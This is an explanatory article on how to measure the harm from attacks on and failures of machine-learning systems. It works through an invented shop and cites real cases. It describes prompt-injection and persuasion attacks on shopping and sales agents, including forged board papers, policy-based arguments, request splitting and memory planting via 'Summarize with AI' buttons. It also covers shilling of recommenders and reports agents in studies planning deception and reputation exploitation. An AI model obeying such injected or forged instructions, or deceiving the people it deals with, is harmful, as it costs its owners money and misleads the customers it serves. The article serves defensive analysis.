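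Two older attacks on security products provide a contrast. In the first, outsiders extracted a list that the antivirus program Cylance used to avoid false alarms. When they inserted text from the list into malicious files, Cylance labelled the files harmless. The trick resembled one that researchers had described for spam filters in 2005, in which a spammer pads a message with innocent words. In the second, outsiders built a copy of a Proofpoint spam filter's model from information that the product placed in emails. They then used the copy to prepare messages that also fooled the original.

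In both cases, the people who found the weakness reported it to the company, and Raff and colleagues identify no criminal loss. They consider the Proofpoint attack low risk because the rest of the company's detection system still worked. Of the eight well-known cases they examine, the tax fraud is the only evasion in which attackers took money. This supports their view that many published attacks pose little practical danger. However, the recent bank cases suggest the danger is already considerable where a single wrong label opens an account or releases a payment.

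### Names that match a banned word

In Marshall and colleagues' example, trolls' abuse of a word leads a model to block it, which locks out people with matching names. This case is harder to classify because the model may not have misclassified anything, since it learned to block a word and then did so.

Whether an output is a misclassification depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If the system's purpose is to find abusive users, locking out an innocent person whose surname contains a banned word is a false positive. But if the developers build their test set by marking every account that contains a banned word as abusive, they will count that lockout as correct, and the measured error rate will be zero. A team has to define the correct label by the system's purpose before it can count errors.

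The case is also hard to classify as a type of attack. Marshall and colleagues list it with attacks in which someone alters a model's input, but the input that causes the lockout is a real, unaltered name. If the system learned the ban from the trolls' messages, data poisoning describes the attack better. It is unclear whether the trolls intended this error. They may have wanted to lock out people with that name, or they may have been amusing themselves without thinking about names. An analyst who ranked threats by the attacker's motive could easily dismiss the second possibility, although the people who can't sign in suffer the same harm in both.

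The cost formula needs an adjustment when the classifier keeps blocking the same people. Imagine a forum with 1,000,000 members, 200 of whom have the banned name. Locking them out lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and would cost €2,000 at the shop's €10 per blocked customer. But the €10 covers a single inconvenience, for a shopper whose next order may succeed, while a member with the banned name fails at every attempt. The forum should count the people locked out and the time they spend locked out, and it should note that the errors all fall on one group.

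The forum may also be slow to learn about the problem, because the members with the best evidence of the error can't sign in to report it there. Once the forum finds out, it can remove the word from the list and restore the accounts within minutes, but the members will still have missed conversations. If the system is still learning from messages, the trolls can also teach it the same word again.

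## When an attacker obtains a discount, refund or other output they want

An attacker-desired output differs from an ordinary error because the attacker chooses it for what it is worth.

Suppose the invented shop's customer-service assistant misreads a date and sends an honest shopper a €40 discount code for a parcel that arrived on time. The shop loses €40, but the mistake is no more likely to happen again. If another shopper discovers that a certain story about a late parcel tends to produce the code, that shopper and their friends can reuse the story. The two codes look identical in the shop's records, but to estimate the harm from the second, the shop has to know what a code is worth to the person asking for it.

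### What attackers want

Patrick Hall's 2019 article for O'Reilly is an early account of how attackers get the outputs they want from a model, written when the models in question were scoring people rather than chatting with them. Hall describes tampering with training labels, and also an insider who edits the code around a lending model so that an absurd combination of values, such as an age of 0 and 99 years at one address, triggers an approval. An outsider who learns which guests a casino's model rewards with free rooms can falsify their own details to look like a big spender.

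Other attackers want access to an account. The man who opened accounts at ABN AMRO needed the bank's software to accept his doctored photos, and an attacker might want the shop's assistant to reset the password on somebody else's account. These outputs are harder to value in money because the attacker earns nothing until they use the account.

An attacker may also want to harm someone other than the model's owner. Hall points out that a poisoned model can deny a group of people the loans or discounts they deserve. A business could also target a rival, for instance by getting the rival's orders flagged as fraud or by pushing its own products above the rival's in a recommendation engine. The model's owner may lose very little, so a team that looks only for its own financial losses could miss the attack.

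### A promise and a working code

An output such as a discount costs the business money only if the attacker can get the model to produce it and the business honours it.

A Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, met only the first condition in 2023. A software engineer noticed that the chatbot on the dealer's website ran on ChatGPT, and Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that he got it to write a computer program. According to Gizmodo, many more people tried to exploit the chatbot after his screenshots spread. In the best-known attempt, recorded in the AI Incident Database, a user typed a few instructions and the chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, calling the offer legally binding. The Decoder reports that others obtained very low prices by posing as the dealership's manager.

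The dealer did not honour the $1 price. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the dealer removed the chatbot, so the harm was some embarrassment and the loss of a sales tool. Motor1 tried to get the same price from chatbots that sold Fords and failed.

A business can be held responsible for what its chatbot says. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. When a chatbot only makes a promise, the business still has time to object. The invented shop does not, because its assistant issues codes that the checkout accepts automatically, so the second condition holds before any employee has seen the conversation.

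*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, warns that an attacker who can steer a model can use the functions it can call as if they were directly available. The shop should therefore plan as though every visitor could create a discount code. Real shops face this problem too. *Claude for commerce*, a sales page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, advertises limits on an agent's authority over carts and refunds, which would be pointless if no shop gave agents that authority.

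### The attacker's arithmetic

Whether an attack is worth repeating depends on a short calculation:

expected gain per attempt = (success rate × value) − cost of the attempt

Suppose attempts to talk the shop's assistant into an undeserved code succeed 2 per cent of the time, a code is worth €40, and an attempt costs €0.10, mostly for a second language model that writes the messages. All of these figures are invented. The attacker can then expect to gain:

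2% × €40 − €0.10 = €0.70

An attacker who automates 50,000 attempts spends €5,000 and obtains about 1,000 codes. A tester could accurately report that the assistant resisted 98 per cent of attacks, but once people have used the codes, the shop has lost €40,000 and the attacker has made a profit of €35,000.

The attack is profitable while the success rate is above 0.25 per cent, or one attempt in 400. Halving the rate to 1 per cent would halve the shop's loss over the same number of attempts, but the attacker would still gain €0.30 per attempt on average and have a reason to make more. The shop could also make attempts more expensive. At a success rate of 2 per cent, the attacker loses money once an attempt costs more than €0.80.

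OWASP recommends limiting how often each user can query a model, partly because this raises the attacker's costs and gives the owner time to notice. At one attempt a minute, 50,000 attempts would take nearly five weeks. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in just over eight hours, so OWASP also suggests limiting total use.

An attack is worth much less to a thief if the assistant can only promise a discount than if it can issue a code. If employees honoured one improper promise in ten, the same formula would give an expected gain of 2% × 10% × €40 − €0.10, or a loss of €0.02 per attempt, and a thief would go elsewhere. At the Chevrolet dealer, nobody was going to hand over a car for $1, and the attempts came from people who wanted a screenshot that would get attention. The formula can include the value of that attention, but the shop would struggle to estimate it.

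The attacker's gain can also differ from the shop's loss. If the attacker has to resell the codes at half price, the gain falls to €0.30 per attempt, but the shop still loses €40 on each code that a buyer uses.

### How sharing multiplies the loss

The calculation so far assumes that each code works once and that each attempt has the same chance of success. Both assumptions may cause it to underestimate the shop's losses.

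At a 2 per cent success rate, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average to obtain a first code, which costs €5. If that code works repeatedly and the attacker posts it on a bargain-hunting forum, 1,000 shoppers can use it. The shop then loses the same €40,000 as before, from a single failure of the assistant. Most of those shoppers may not know that anyone obtained the code improperly.

Attackers can also share the method. A success rate of 2 per cent could mean that every message has a small chance of working, or that 2 per cent of messages work nearly every time. In the second case, the attacker pays about €5 to find a good message and can then obtain 1,000 codes with roughly 1,000 attempts, for about €100 instead of €5,000. Real assistants probably fall in between, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

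Hall similarly warned in 2019 that people who learned how to get an undeserved discount could share the strategy and cause large losses. Hall suggested counting how many similar cases a model has recently processed and sending suspicious ones to a person. This would catch people less easily if they reworded a shared message instead of copying it.

### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* provides the most detailed evidence on undeserved discounts. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge and some baskets of snacks. They instructed the model to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

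Employees talked the model into providing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When someone questioned this, the model announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it went back to offering them within days.

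The shop lost money, but persuasion was only one of the reasons. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes that it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid, and it often quoted prices without any research. The figures do not separate losses caused by persuasion from those caused by poor pricing. Employees were quick to ask for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. The model refused those requests, but it was not as firm about requests for a lower price. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree.

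Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent that acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. After Anthropic added this agent, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half.

These improvements are less impressive than they look. The chief-executive agent denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. A manager who had defined the problem as "too many discount codes" would have recorded a success while customers received refunds and credits instead. This is a reason for the invented shop to list everything of value that its assistant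 can grant and to track the total.

The chief executive also ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thought it shared many of the same blind spots. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic wondered whether this happened despite the chief executive. Anthropic gave more credit to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because employees asked less often, rather than because a smaller share of their requests succeeded.

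Anthropic then let nearly 70 journalists use a similar machine in their newsroom for three weeks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account republished by To Vima. One reporter sent more than 140 messages before the agent declared a day when everything was free. A colleague then cited a made-up company rule, and the agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and the business went more than $1,000 into debt.

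The journalists later received the newer version, with the chief-executive agent in charge, and it rejected price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages produced forged board papers that suspended the chief executive's authority. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

The attack could be worthwhile even though no thief would spend hours typing 140 messages for one packet of crisps, because the price fell for everyone in the newsroom and a program could send the same messages for very little money. An Anthropic manager said the model had fewer guardrails than the company's public products, which made the machine an easier target than many commercial systems. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as the long conversations filled its context window.

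By June 2026 the agents were performing better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs had moved on to running shops and cafés, and that its co-founder doubted humans could run the vending machine much better. Before a conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick one of its purchasing agents. The agent refused a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which was meant to make the request look official.

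This result is encouraging after the forged board papers, but a test of this size cannot rule out a profitable attack. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 25 independent attempts will all fail. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below the invented shop's break-even point of 0.25 per cent, testers would need about 1,200 attempts with no successes.

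### Measured success rates

The results of larger tests depend heavily on what counts as success. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages in which customers sought undeserved benefits, across ten kinds of customer service, and sent them to five widely used models. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply, including their own, from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and the most consistently effective technique was to split a request into parts that each looked innocent.

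The models in this test could only write text, not issue refunds, so Zhang measured promises rather than actual refunds. Zhang also scored only the first reply, which could understate the danger from someone as persistent as the reporter who used 140 messages.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents that could call functions to refund orders and grant store credit. When the testers stated a malicious goal openly, the customer-service agents complied only with requests for financial fraud, one of six categories tested. The others included disclosing personal data and deleting records in bulk. Messages optimised to succeed achieved financial fraud 95 per cent of the time against agents based on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

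This matches what happened in Anthropic's office, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* offers an explanation. Bulk deletion is suspicious whoever requests it, but store credit is appropriate for some customers and not others. The function call is the same either way, so the agent can tell whether to issue the credit only by checking the request against the company's policy.

At a success rate of 95 per cent, the hypothetical attacker would gain €37.90 per attempt. The formula leaves out the cost of optimising the message, so it overstates the profit from a small attack. The attacker only has to optimise the message once and can then reuse it, so this cost per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows.

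Attackers who know the policy have an advantage. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built a group of AI agents that play a dishonest customer and plan their arguments around the company's own rules. This worked better than emotional appeals, coercion or well-known tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. Several simple defences gave some protection, but not enough. A shop can't easily keep its refund policy secret, since honest customers need to read it, and a dishonest argument based on the policy may look much like a genuine complaint.

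### When the other party is also a machine

An attacker does not have to plan each deception. *EvoEmo* (2025) selected selling agents through an evolutionary process that rewarded only the price they obtained over several rounds of negotiation. The agents drifted into psychological pressure and mild deception, which the process found more easily than an equally profitable honest approach.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found similar behaviour in a simulated market where buyers relied on sellers' reputations. Although nobody told the selling agents to cheat, their reasoning showed that all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them. About 63 per cent also showed an intention to return under a new identity. They mostly ignored weaknesses that offered little profit. This is consistent with an attacker weighing profit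 against both effort and the risk of getting caught, although the figures describe intentions, not money taken from buyers.

These sellers were trying to exploit buyers, but a customer's shopping agent could also mislead the invented shop's assistant. The customer might ask only for a good price and never learn how the agent got it. The shop would lose the same €40, but blocking the customer as a fraudster would be unfair.

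A seller can also win undeserved business without deceiving anyone. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy from other AI agents in a simulated market. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, and responding quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Customers would be worse off, but it would be odd to classify a fast reply as an attack.

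### The skilful haggler

The invented shop faces the same difficulty if it lets its assistant bargain. Suppose the assistant may take up to 15 per cent off last season's coats. A customer argues patiently, points to a loose button, threatens to leave and gets the full 15 per cent. The shop would have preferred full price. Is this an attacker-desired output?

By definition, the owner would not have allowed such an output. The test for this should be whether the owner's rules allow the output when the facts those rules depend on are true. It cannot be what the owner would have done with complete knowledge, because an owner who knew the highest price a customer was willing to pay would never grant that customer a discount, and every successful haggle would count as an attack. The rule about coats does not depend on what the customer could afford, so the haggler has done nothing wrong.

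| What the customer does | Within the assistant's authority? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains hard and gets 15 per cent off a coat | Yes | Legitimate bargain |
| Invents a late delivery and gets a €40 code | No, because the delivery was on time | Attacker-desired output |
| Poses as a manager and gets 60 per cent off | No | Attacker-desired output |
| Asks politely and gets 60 per cent off | No | Ordinary error |

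The size of a discount is not enough to determine whether a customer is an attacker. The assistant may properly give the €40 code to someone whose parcel really was late, and the last two customers receive the same 60 per cent discount. The polite customer becomes an attacker only if they discover the mistake and come back to exploit it.

A buyer's bargaining skill does not settle whether a discount counts as harm either. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained to haggle as a buyer. Against a seller who begged for a quick sale, it scored about 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. It bargained harder, and walked away without a deal in nearly a quarter of cases. A seller with authority to accept a low price has not lost anything the owner refused to offer, though some people may find it distasteful to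 press a desperate seller.

The shop also can't rely on the losing side to feel cheated. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, and the agents in the main market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. They had all agreed to let an agent bargain, so the deals were legitimate by the test above, but most of us would want to know if our agent was the weaker one.

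Some cases remain unclear. A customer who falsely claims to have seen the coat cheaper elsewhere is bluffing, which is a normal part of haggling. But if the shop promises to match competitors' prices, the same lie is a false claim for money. A customer might also type an instruction that makes the assistant grant the maximum discount without any bargaining. The assistant is authorised to give that discount, but the customer has replaced the shop's instructions instead of giving the assistant a reason to use its discretion. The shop should count this as an attack, because the same method might work on something more valuable.

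The test also fails if the owner never wrote rules. Anthropic told its AI shopkeeper to make a profit and let it set prices, so it is hard to tell whether an employee who simply asked for a discount got something Anthropic would have refused. The case of the forged board papers is much easier to judge.

Legitimate bargaining can still be expensive for a shop. If every customer sends an agent that always obtains the full 15 per cent discount, the discounted price becomes the normal price. The shop has no reason to treat these customers as attackers, but it does have a pricing problem, which it can solve by raising the starting price or no longer letting the assistant bargain.

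## When an attacker steers a recommendation engine

Unlike the €40 discount code, a seller's five-star review of their own product makes money only if it changes what many other shoppers see and some of them then buy the product. The attacker targets the invented shop's recommendation engine.

### Predicting taste from other people's behaviour

Many recommendation engines use collaborative filtering, which uses the behaviour of similar people to predict what a person will like. Aditya Chichani, an engineer at Walmart, describes two versions in the Data Skeptic podcast interview *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*. A user-based engine finds the people whose ratings are most similar to a shopper's and recommends what they liked. An item-based engine compares products. If people who buy a television often buy a home cinema too, the engine shows the home cinema to the next television buyer.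 Either version can use clicks and purchases in place of ratings.

The engine bases its predictions about an item only on what people have done with it, so anyone who can generate activity can influence those predictions. An attacker opens accounts and gives each one a plausible customer history. This is a form of data poisoning, and researchers often call it shilling, after the accomplices who pose as customers and praise a seller's goods. A "push" attack promotes an item so that more people see it, and a "nuke" attack demotes an item so that fewer people do.

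*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with a reader, Alice, and an author, Eve, who wants the engine to recommend her book. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a similarity of 1.0 is a perfect match.

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
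| Most similar genuine reader | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Eve's false profile | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the engine relies on the single most similar reader, the attack raises its prediction of Alice's rating for Eve's book from 0.0 to 1.0. Relying on the three most similar readers doesn't help, because Eve has added several profiles and two of them are now among the three.

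Eve could rarely copy a stranger's ratings this exactly. An easier method is to give high ratings to current best-sellers. So many people have rated these that the false profiles will resemble some real user's.

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), use two measures of success:

prediction shift = average change in the item's predicted rating, over all users

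hit ratio = users whose recommended list includes the item ÷ all users tested

### Twenty false ratings

Suppose the invented shop simply ranks coats by their average rating and has room for one on its front page. One coat has 50 ratings that average 3.6, and its main rival averages 3.9 (these figures are invented too). The seller of the first coat adds 20 false five-star ratings:

(50 × 3.6 + 20 × 5) ÷ 70 = 280 ÷ 70 = 4.0

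The coat overtakes its rival and appears on the front page. Every visitor sees the same average, so the prediction shift is 0.4, and the hit ratio goes from zero to 100 per cent. If the rival had averaged 4.1, the prediction shift would still have been 0.4, but the hit ratio would have stayed at zero. A seller cares about the hit ratio because shoppers rarely look far down a list.

Fourteen false ratings would have been enough to raise the coat's average above 3.9. If the coat had started with 5,000 ratings, the seller would have needed 1,364. The seller could also lower the rival's average. If the rival has 50 ratings too, six one-star ratings would take it from 3.9 to just below 3.6. Lowering the rival's average takes fewer ratings here because one star is much further from that average than five stars are from the coat's.

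Real engines are more complicated. A personalised engine gives a false profile weight only when recommending products to shoppers who resemble that profile, and it may combine ratings with clicks, returns and account age. A shop can also accept ratings only from people who bought the product, but this barrier is weaker when the attacker is the seller. If the coat costs €60 and the shop keeps a 10 per cent commission, a seller who buys their own coat gets €54 back. Twenty false purchases therefore cost the seller €120 in commission, plus postage.

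### Experiments with false profiles

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) used almost a million film ratings from 7,463 MovieLens users. They added 100 false users, about 1.3 per cent of the total, to promote 22 films. The attack raised a user-based engine's predicted ratings for those films by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The average number of those films in each user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.

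An operator could easily have missed this, because the engine's average error across films rose by no more than 0.023 points in any of Lam and Riedl's attacks. But the false users were crude. Each one rated every film in the catalogue, and Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator who looked for such users would find them. Films with few ratings were the easiest to push on the user-based engine. This is awkward for a shop, since new products have few ratings and their sellers have a lot to gain.

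The item-based engine was more resistant. The same attack moved its predictions by less than half a point, and on average fewer than one of the 22 films reached a user's top 40. One attempt to make the films appear less often made them appear more than three times as often as before. Lam and Riedl recommended item-based engines partly for this reason.

A year later, Mobasher and colleagues got around that defence by targeting people with a particular taste. Their false profiles gave the highest rating to the target film and to well-known horror films such as *Alien* and *The Shining*, and the lowest to everything else. When the false profiles equalled 1 per cent of users, the engine recommended the target to horror fans far more often. A seller might prefer this to a general attack, since showing a ski jacket to people who never ski is of little use. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*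 (2007) concluded that both types of engine were highly vulnerable to some attacks, and that engines combining several methods might be more robust.

*New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated*, from the security company F-Secure, describes a 2021 test in which researchers trained simple models on records of who had retweeted whom on Twitter. They added retweets between chosen accounts, retrained the models, and checked whether a small control group now received recommendations to follow a particular account. A very small number of added retweets was enough to produce those recommendations. F-Secure could not tell how closely its models resembled Twitter's own and called the results illustrative.

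Sceptics have long replied that such attacks need too many accounts. If the attacker has to control 1 per cent of users, an attack on a platform with a million users requires 10,000 false accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number by having the false accounts first promote a different product that is easier to get recommended. The same accounts also interact with the product the attacker wants to sell, so that the engine learns to associate the two.

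On Amazon book data, false accounts equal to 0.05 per cent of users raised the target book's hit ratio in a list of 20 from zero to 0.38 per cent, and accounts equal to 0.1 per cent raised it to 1.14 per cent. An older method had no effect on the same engine at either level.

A hit ratio of 1.14 per cent would mean 11,400 people on a platform with a million target users, but the result may not hold at that scale. In the experiment, 0.1 per cent came to only ten false accounts. The gains were also less convincing for a film that the engines already recommended to 5 to 7 per cent of users. Most of those gains were 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, while pairs of measurements with no attack differed by 0.2 to 0.6. Mao and colleagues did not test whether the accounts would get past a live platform's defences against abuse.

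Evidence from live platforms is scarcer, partly because companies rarely share data that could help attackers, as Chichani explains. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have successfully attacked YouTube, Amazon and Yelp, and that companies including Amazon and eBay have reported real attacks. Newer false profiles contain reviews as well as ratings, and a language model can write the reviews.

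### Listings written for a language model

A shopping assistant based on a language model can read product pages and reviews directly, so an attacker may need only one page of text rather than hundreds of accounts. Shoppers are using these assistants more. Adobe expected AI-assisted traffic to American shopping sites to rise by 130 per cent in the 2026 holiday season, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026).

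*SCI-Defense* (2026) studies a typical setup in which a search returns about ten listings and a language model ranks them. The attacker controls one listing and tries to get it into the top few places. They might add a few first-person testimonials, or a seemingly careful comparison that concludes in favour of their own product. Altering one listing takes very little work, but that listing makes up about a tenth of what the model reads, compared with a tenth of one per cent for the attacker with false accounts.

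The added text can look ordinary. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes short additions to a product description that raise the product in a model's ranking while remaining plausible to shoppers. In one of the attacks in *GEO-Bench* (2026), the attacker may add at most 60 words and may not address the AI or use words such as "best" or "recommend", so the text must rely on specific benefits, comparisons and guarantees.

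In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine AI models made 6,156 shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time, although Claude Opus never did.

The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 per cent recommended shopping there and 9 per cent warned against it. Scams seemed most likely to displace smaller brands.

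Podqi's figures measure how often shoppers are exposed to risky sites, but not how much of that exposure is due to manipulation. A chatbot can send someone to a bad shop simply because it searched badly. To measure the effect of an attack, a tester has to ask the same question with and without the altered page, as Lam and Riedl did when they compared recommendations before and after adding false users.

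### Hidden text and planted memories

Some sellers give the assistant instructions that the shopper can't see. In *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, Walsh (2026) traces the method to website owners who put white text on a white background to rank higher in search results. The same trick has now appeared as a prompt injection in an American court filing.

Instructions on a page stop affecting an assistant once it finishes working with that page, unless they are saved to its memory. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in a conversation weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the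 button.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners can easily add such a button with free software.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not measure how often an assistant's recommendations changed. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour in Copilot, its own assistant. The method reaches only people who click, but it needs to add just one sentence to the assistant's memory for each person.

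### A loss that nobody reports

In the invented shop, the website acts on the engine's output by displaying the promoted coat, and some shoppers buy it instead of the rival coat. The harm is spread across many shoppers, who each get a slightly worse coat, and honest sellers who lose sales.

The shop will struggle to notice the attack, because no single output looks wrong. An employee can check whether a fraud label is correct, but a recommended coat is only something the visitor might or might not have liked. An employee who checked 300 recommendations by hand would probably find them all reasonable. F-Secure's *How AI is already being poisoned against you* (2020) makes the same point about shoppers, who may find a suggestion odd but move on.

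Chichani suggests detecting an attack by comparing accounts and looking for profiles that resemble unusually many others and always give one product the highest or lowest rating. Attackers can make detection harder by adding false behaviour slowly, since many methods look for sudden changes.

The shop may also have little reason to look for the attack, because it can profit from it for a time. Suppose the rival coat costs €50, the promoted coat costs €60, and the attack moves 200 sales from the rival to the promoted coat (these figures are also invented). At a 10 per cent commission, the shop earns €200 more, while the rival's seller loses €10,000 in sales. A manager who judged the engine by revenue would conclude that it had improved.

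Returns may turn the profit into a loss. If 40 disappointed buyers return the coat, the shop loses €240 in commission and spends another €200 on postage, at €5 a parcel. It is then €240 worse off than if nobody had attacked. But the returns arrive weeks after the sales, and the shop may blame them on a poor coat and never suspect the ratings.

Undoing the attack is difficult too. According to F-Secure, the shop would have to search its records for the false behaviour, remove it, and retrain an earlier version of the engine on the remaining data. If the attacker's accounts look like real customers, the shop may be unable to tell which to remove. F-Secure thinks large sites face so many attacks that they usually leave poisoned models as they are. This may be too pessimistic for a small shop that can retrain its engine overnight.

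Even a perfect clean-up would not undo all of the attack's effects. Genuine shoppers bought the coat while it was on the front page, and their purchases now count in its favour. The attack may also have influenced their ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction the site showed them.

### Where marketing becomes manipulation

All sellers try to influence what shoppers see, and most of their methods are harmless. They take better photographs, cut their prices, pay for labelled advertisements or ask satisfied customers to leave reviews. The shop needs a way to distinguish these methods from attacks, or it will treat legitimate sellers as attackers.

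*GEO-Bench* offers one possible way to identify manipulation. It asks a language model to judge whether a text is there to influence an AI ranking or to describe the item to a human reader. This works for hidden white text and strings of gibberish, which no shopper would read. It works less well when a seller adds a coat's exact weight because assistants seem to favour precise figures. The seller wants to influence the ranking, but the weight is also useful to shoppers. A well-written but invented guarantee could also pass as a description.

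A more useful test is whether the information is true and whether the people it affects could find out about it. The coat's exact weight meets both conditions. False profiles fail the first, because twenty ratings from one seller imply twenty customers who do not exist. Hidden text fails the second even if every word of it is accurate. The planted memory also fails the second, and Microsoft compares it to adware because users neither know about it nor agree to it.

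Coordinated enthusiasm is harder to judge. Suppose 500 fans of a band agree to play its new album on the same day. They are real people who like the music, and they may have organised this in public. But the engine counts their plays as 500 separate discoveries, even though they all followed from one message. F-Secure found it difficult to distinguish deliberate manipulation from what had become normal behaviour on social networks. A streaming service could reasonably give such a burst less weight without treating the fans as attackers. It would have more reason to treat one fan with 500 accounts as an attacker, because 499 of those listeners are invented.

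The operator can also steer the recommendations. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes chatbots that put undisclosed personalised advertising in their answers. Many participants in the research said the AI had affected their decisions. If the invented shop took money to favour a coat without labelling the placement as paid, shoppers would be no better off than if the seller had faked the ratings. Yet this would not count as an attacker-desired output, because the shop's owner allowed it. A team that looks only for attackers will miss it, so the shop should apply the same questions to its own paid placements.

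## When the model becomes unreliable in daily operations

A model can start to fail large numbers of people without an attacker being involved. Suppose the invented shop's fraud classifier works well on Monday but starts blocking long-time customers on Tuesday. Such a loss of reliability can take several forms.

Errors may increase overnight, as they do here, or gradually, by a few orders a day. The model may also become less confident, so scores that were very high or very low move toward the middle and the payment system's threshold no longer separates the orders well. Too many false alarms can overwhelm the employees who check flagged cases. In an outage, the model produces nothing, which makes the failure easy to notice.

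### One symptom with several causes

If the classifier starts to block three times as many honest orders as before, somebody may have damaged the training data to make it worse in general, an attack called indiscriminate data poisoning. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the site and alters the figures, and the company keeps training on them.

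The cause could just as well be innocent. A broken data feed might report every account as zero days old, making long-standing customers look new. Drift could also be the cause, for example if shoppers send more presents in December to addresses they have never used. If the shop rents the classifier, the supplier may have updated it. Badly labelled or unrepresentative training data can also degrade a model, much as poisoning does (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

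The shop can work out what a tripling would cost, and decide what to do on the first day, before it knows which of these caused it. It needs to know the cause only to make a lasting repair.

An incident at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, followed this pattern. One of its machine-learning models scores each request to help websites recognise and block bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled one of the model's configuration files with duplicate entries, and the file grew past a size limit (Cloudflare, 2025). On the newer version of Cloudflare's software, this stopped traffic and visitors saw an error page. On the older version, traffic continued but every request received a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also turned away many human visitors. Those that did not use it were unaffected.

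Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also happened to go down. The network recovered and failed repeatedly because the system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad. At 13:05, while still investigating, the engineers reduced the harm by moving two affected services to an older version of the software. They were not confident of the cause until about half an hour later. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, roughly three hours after the first errors, when they replaced the bad file with an earlier one.

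### What each day of delay costs

The harm from a loss of reliability depends on how long it lasts:

harm = (extra errors per day × cost of each × days until someone notices and fixes the fault) + cost of working without the model

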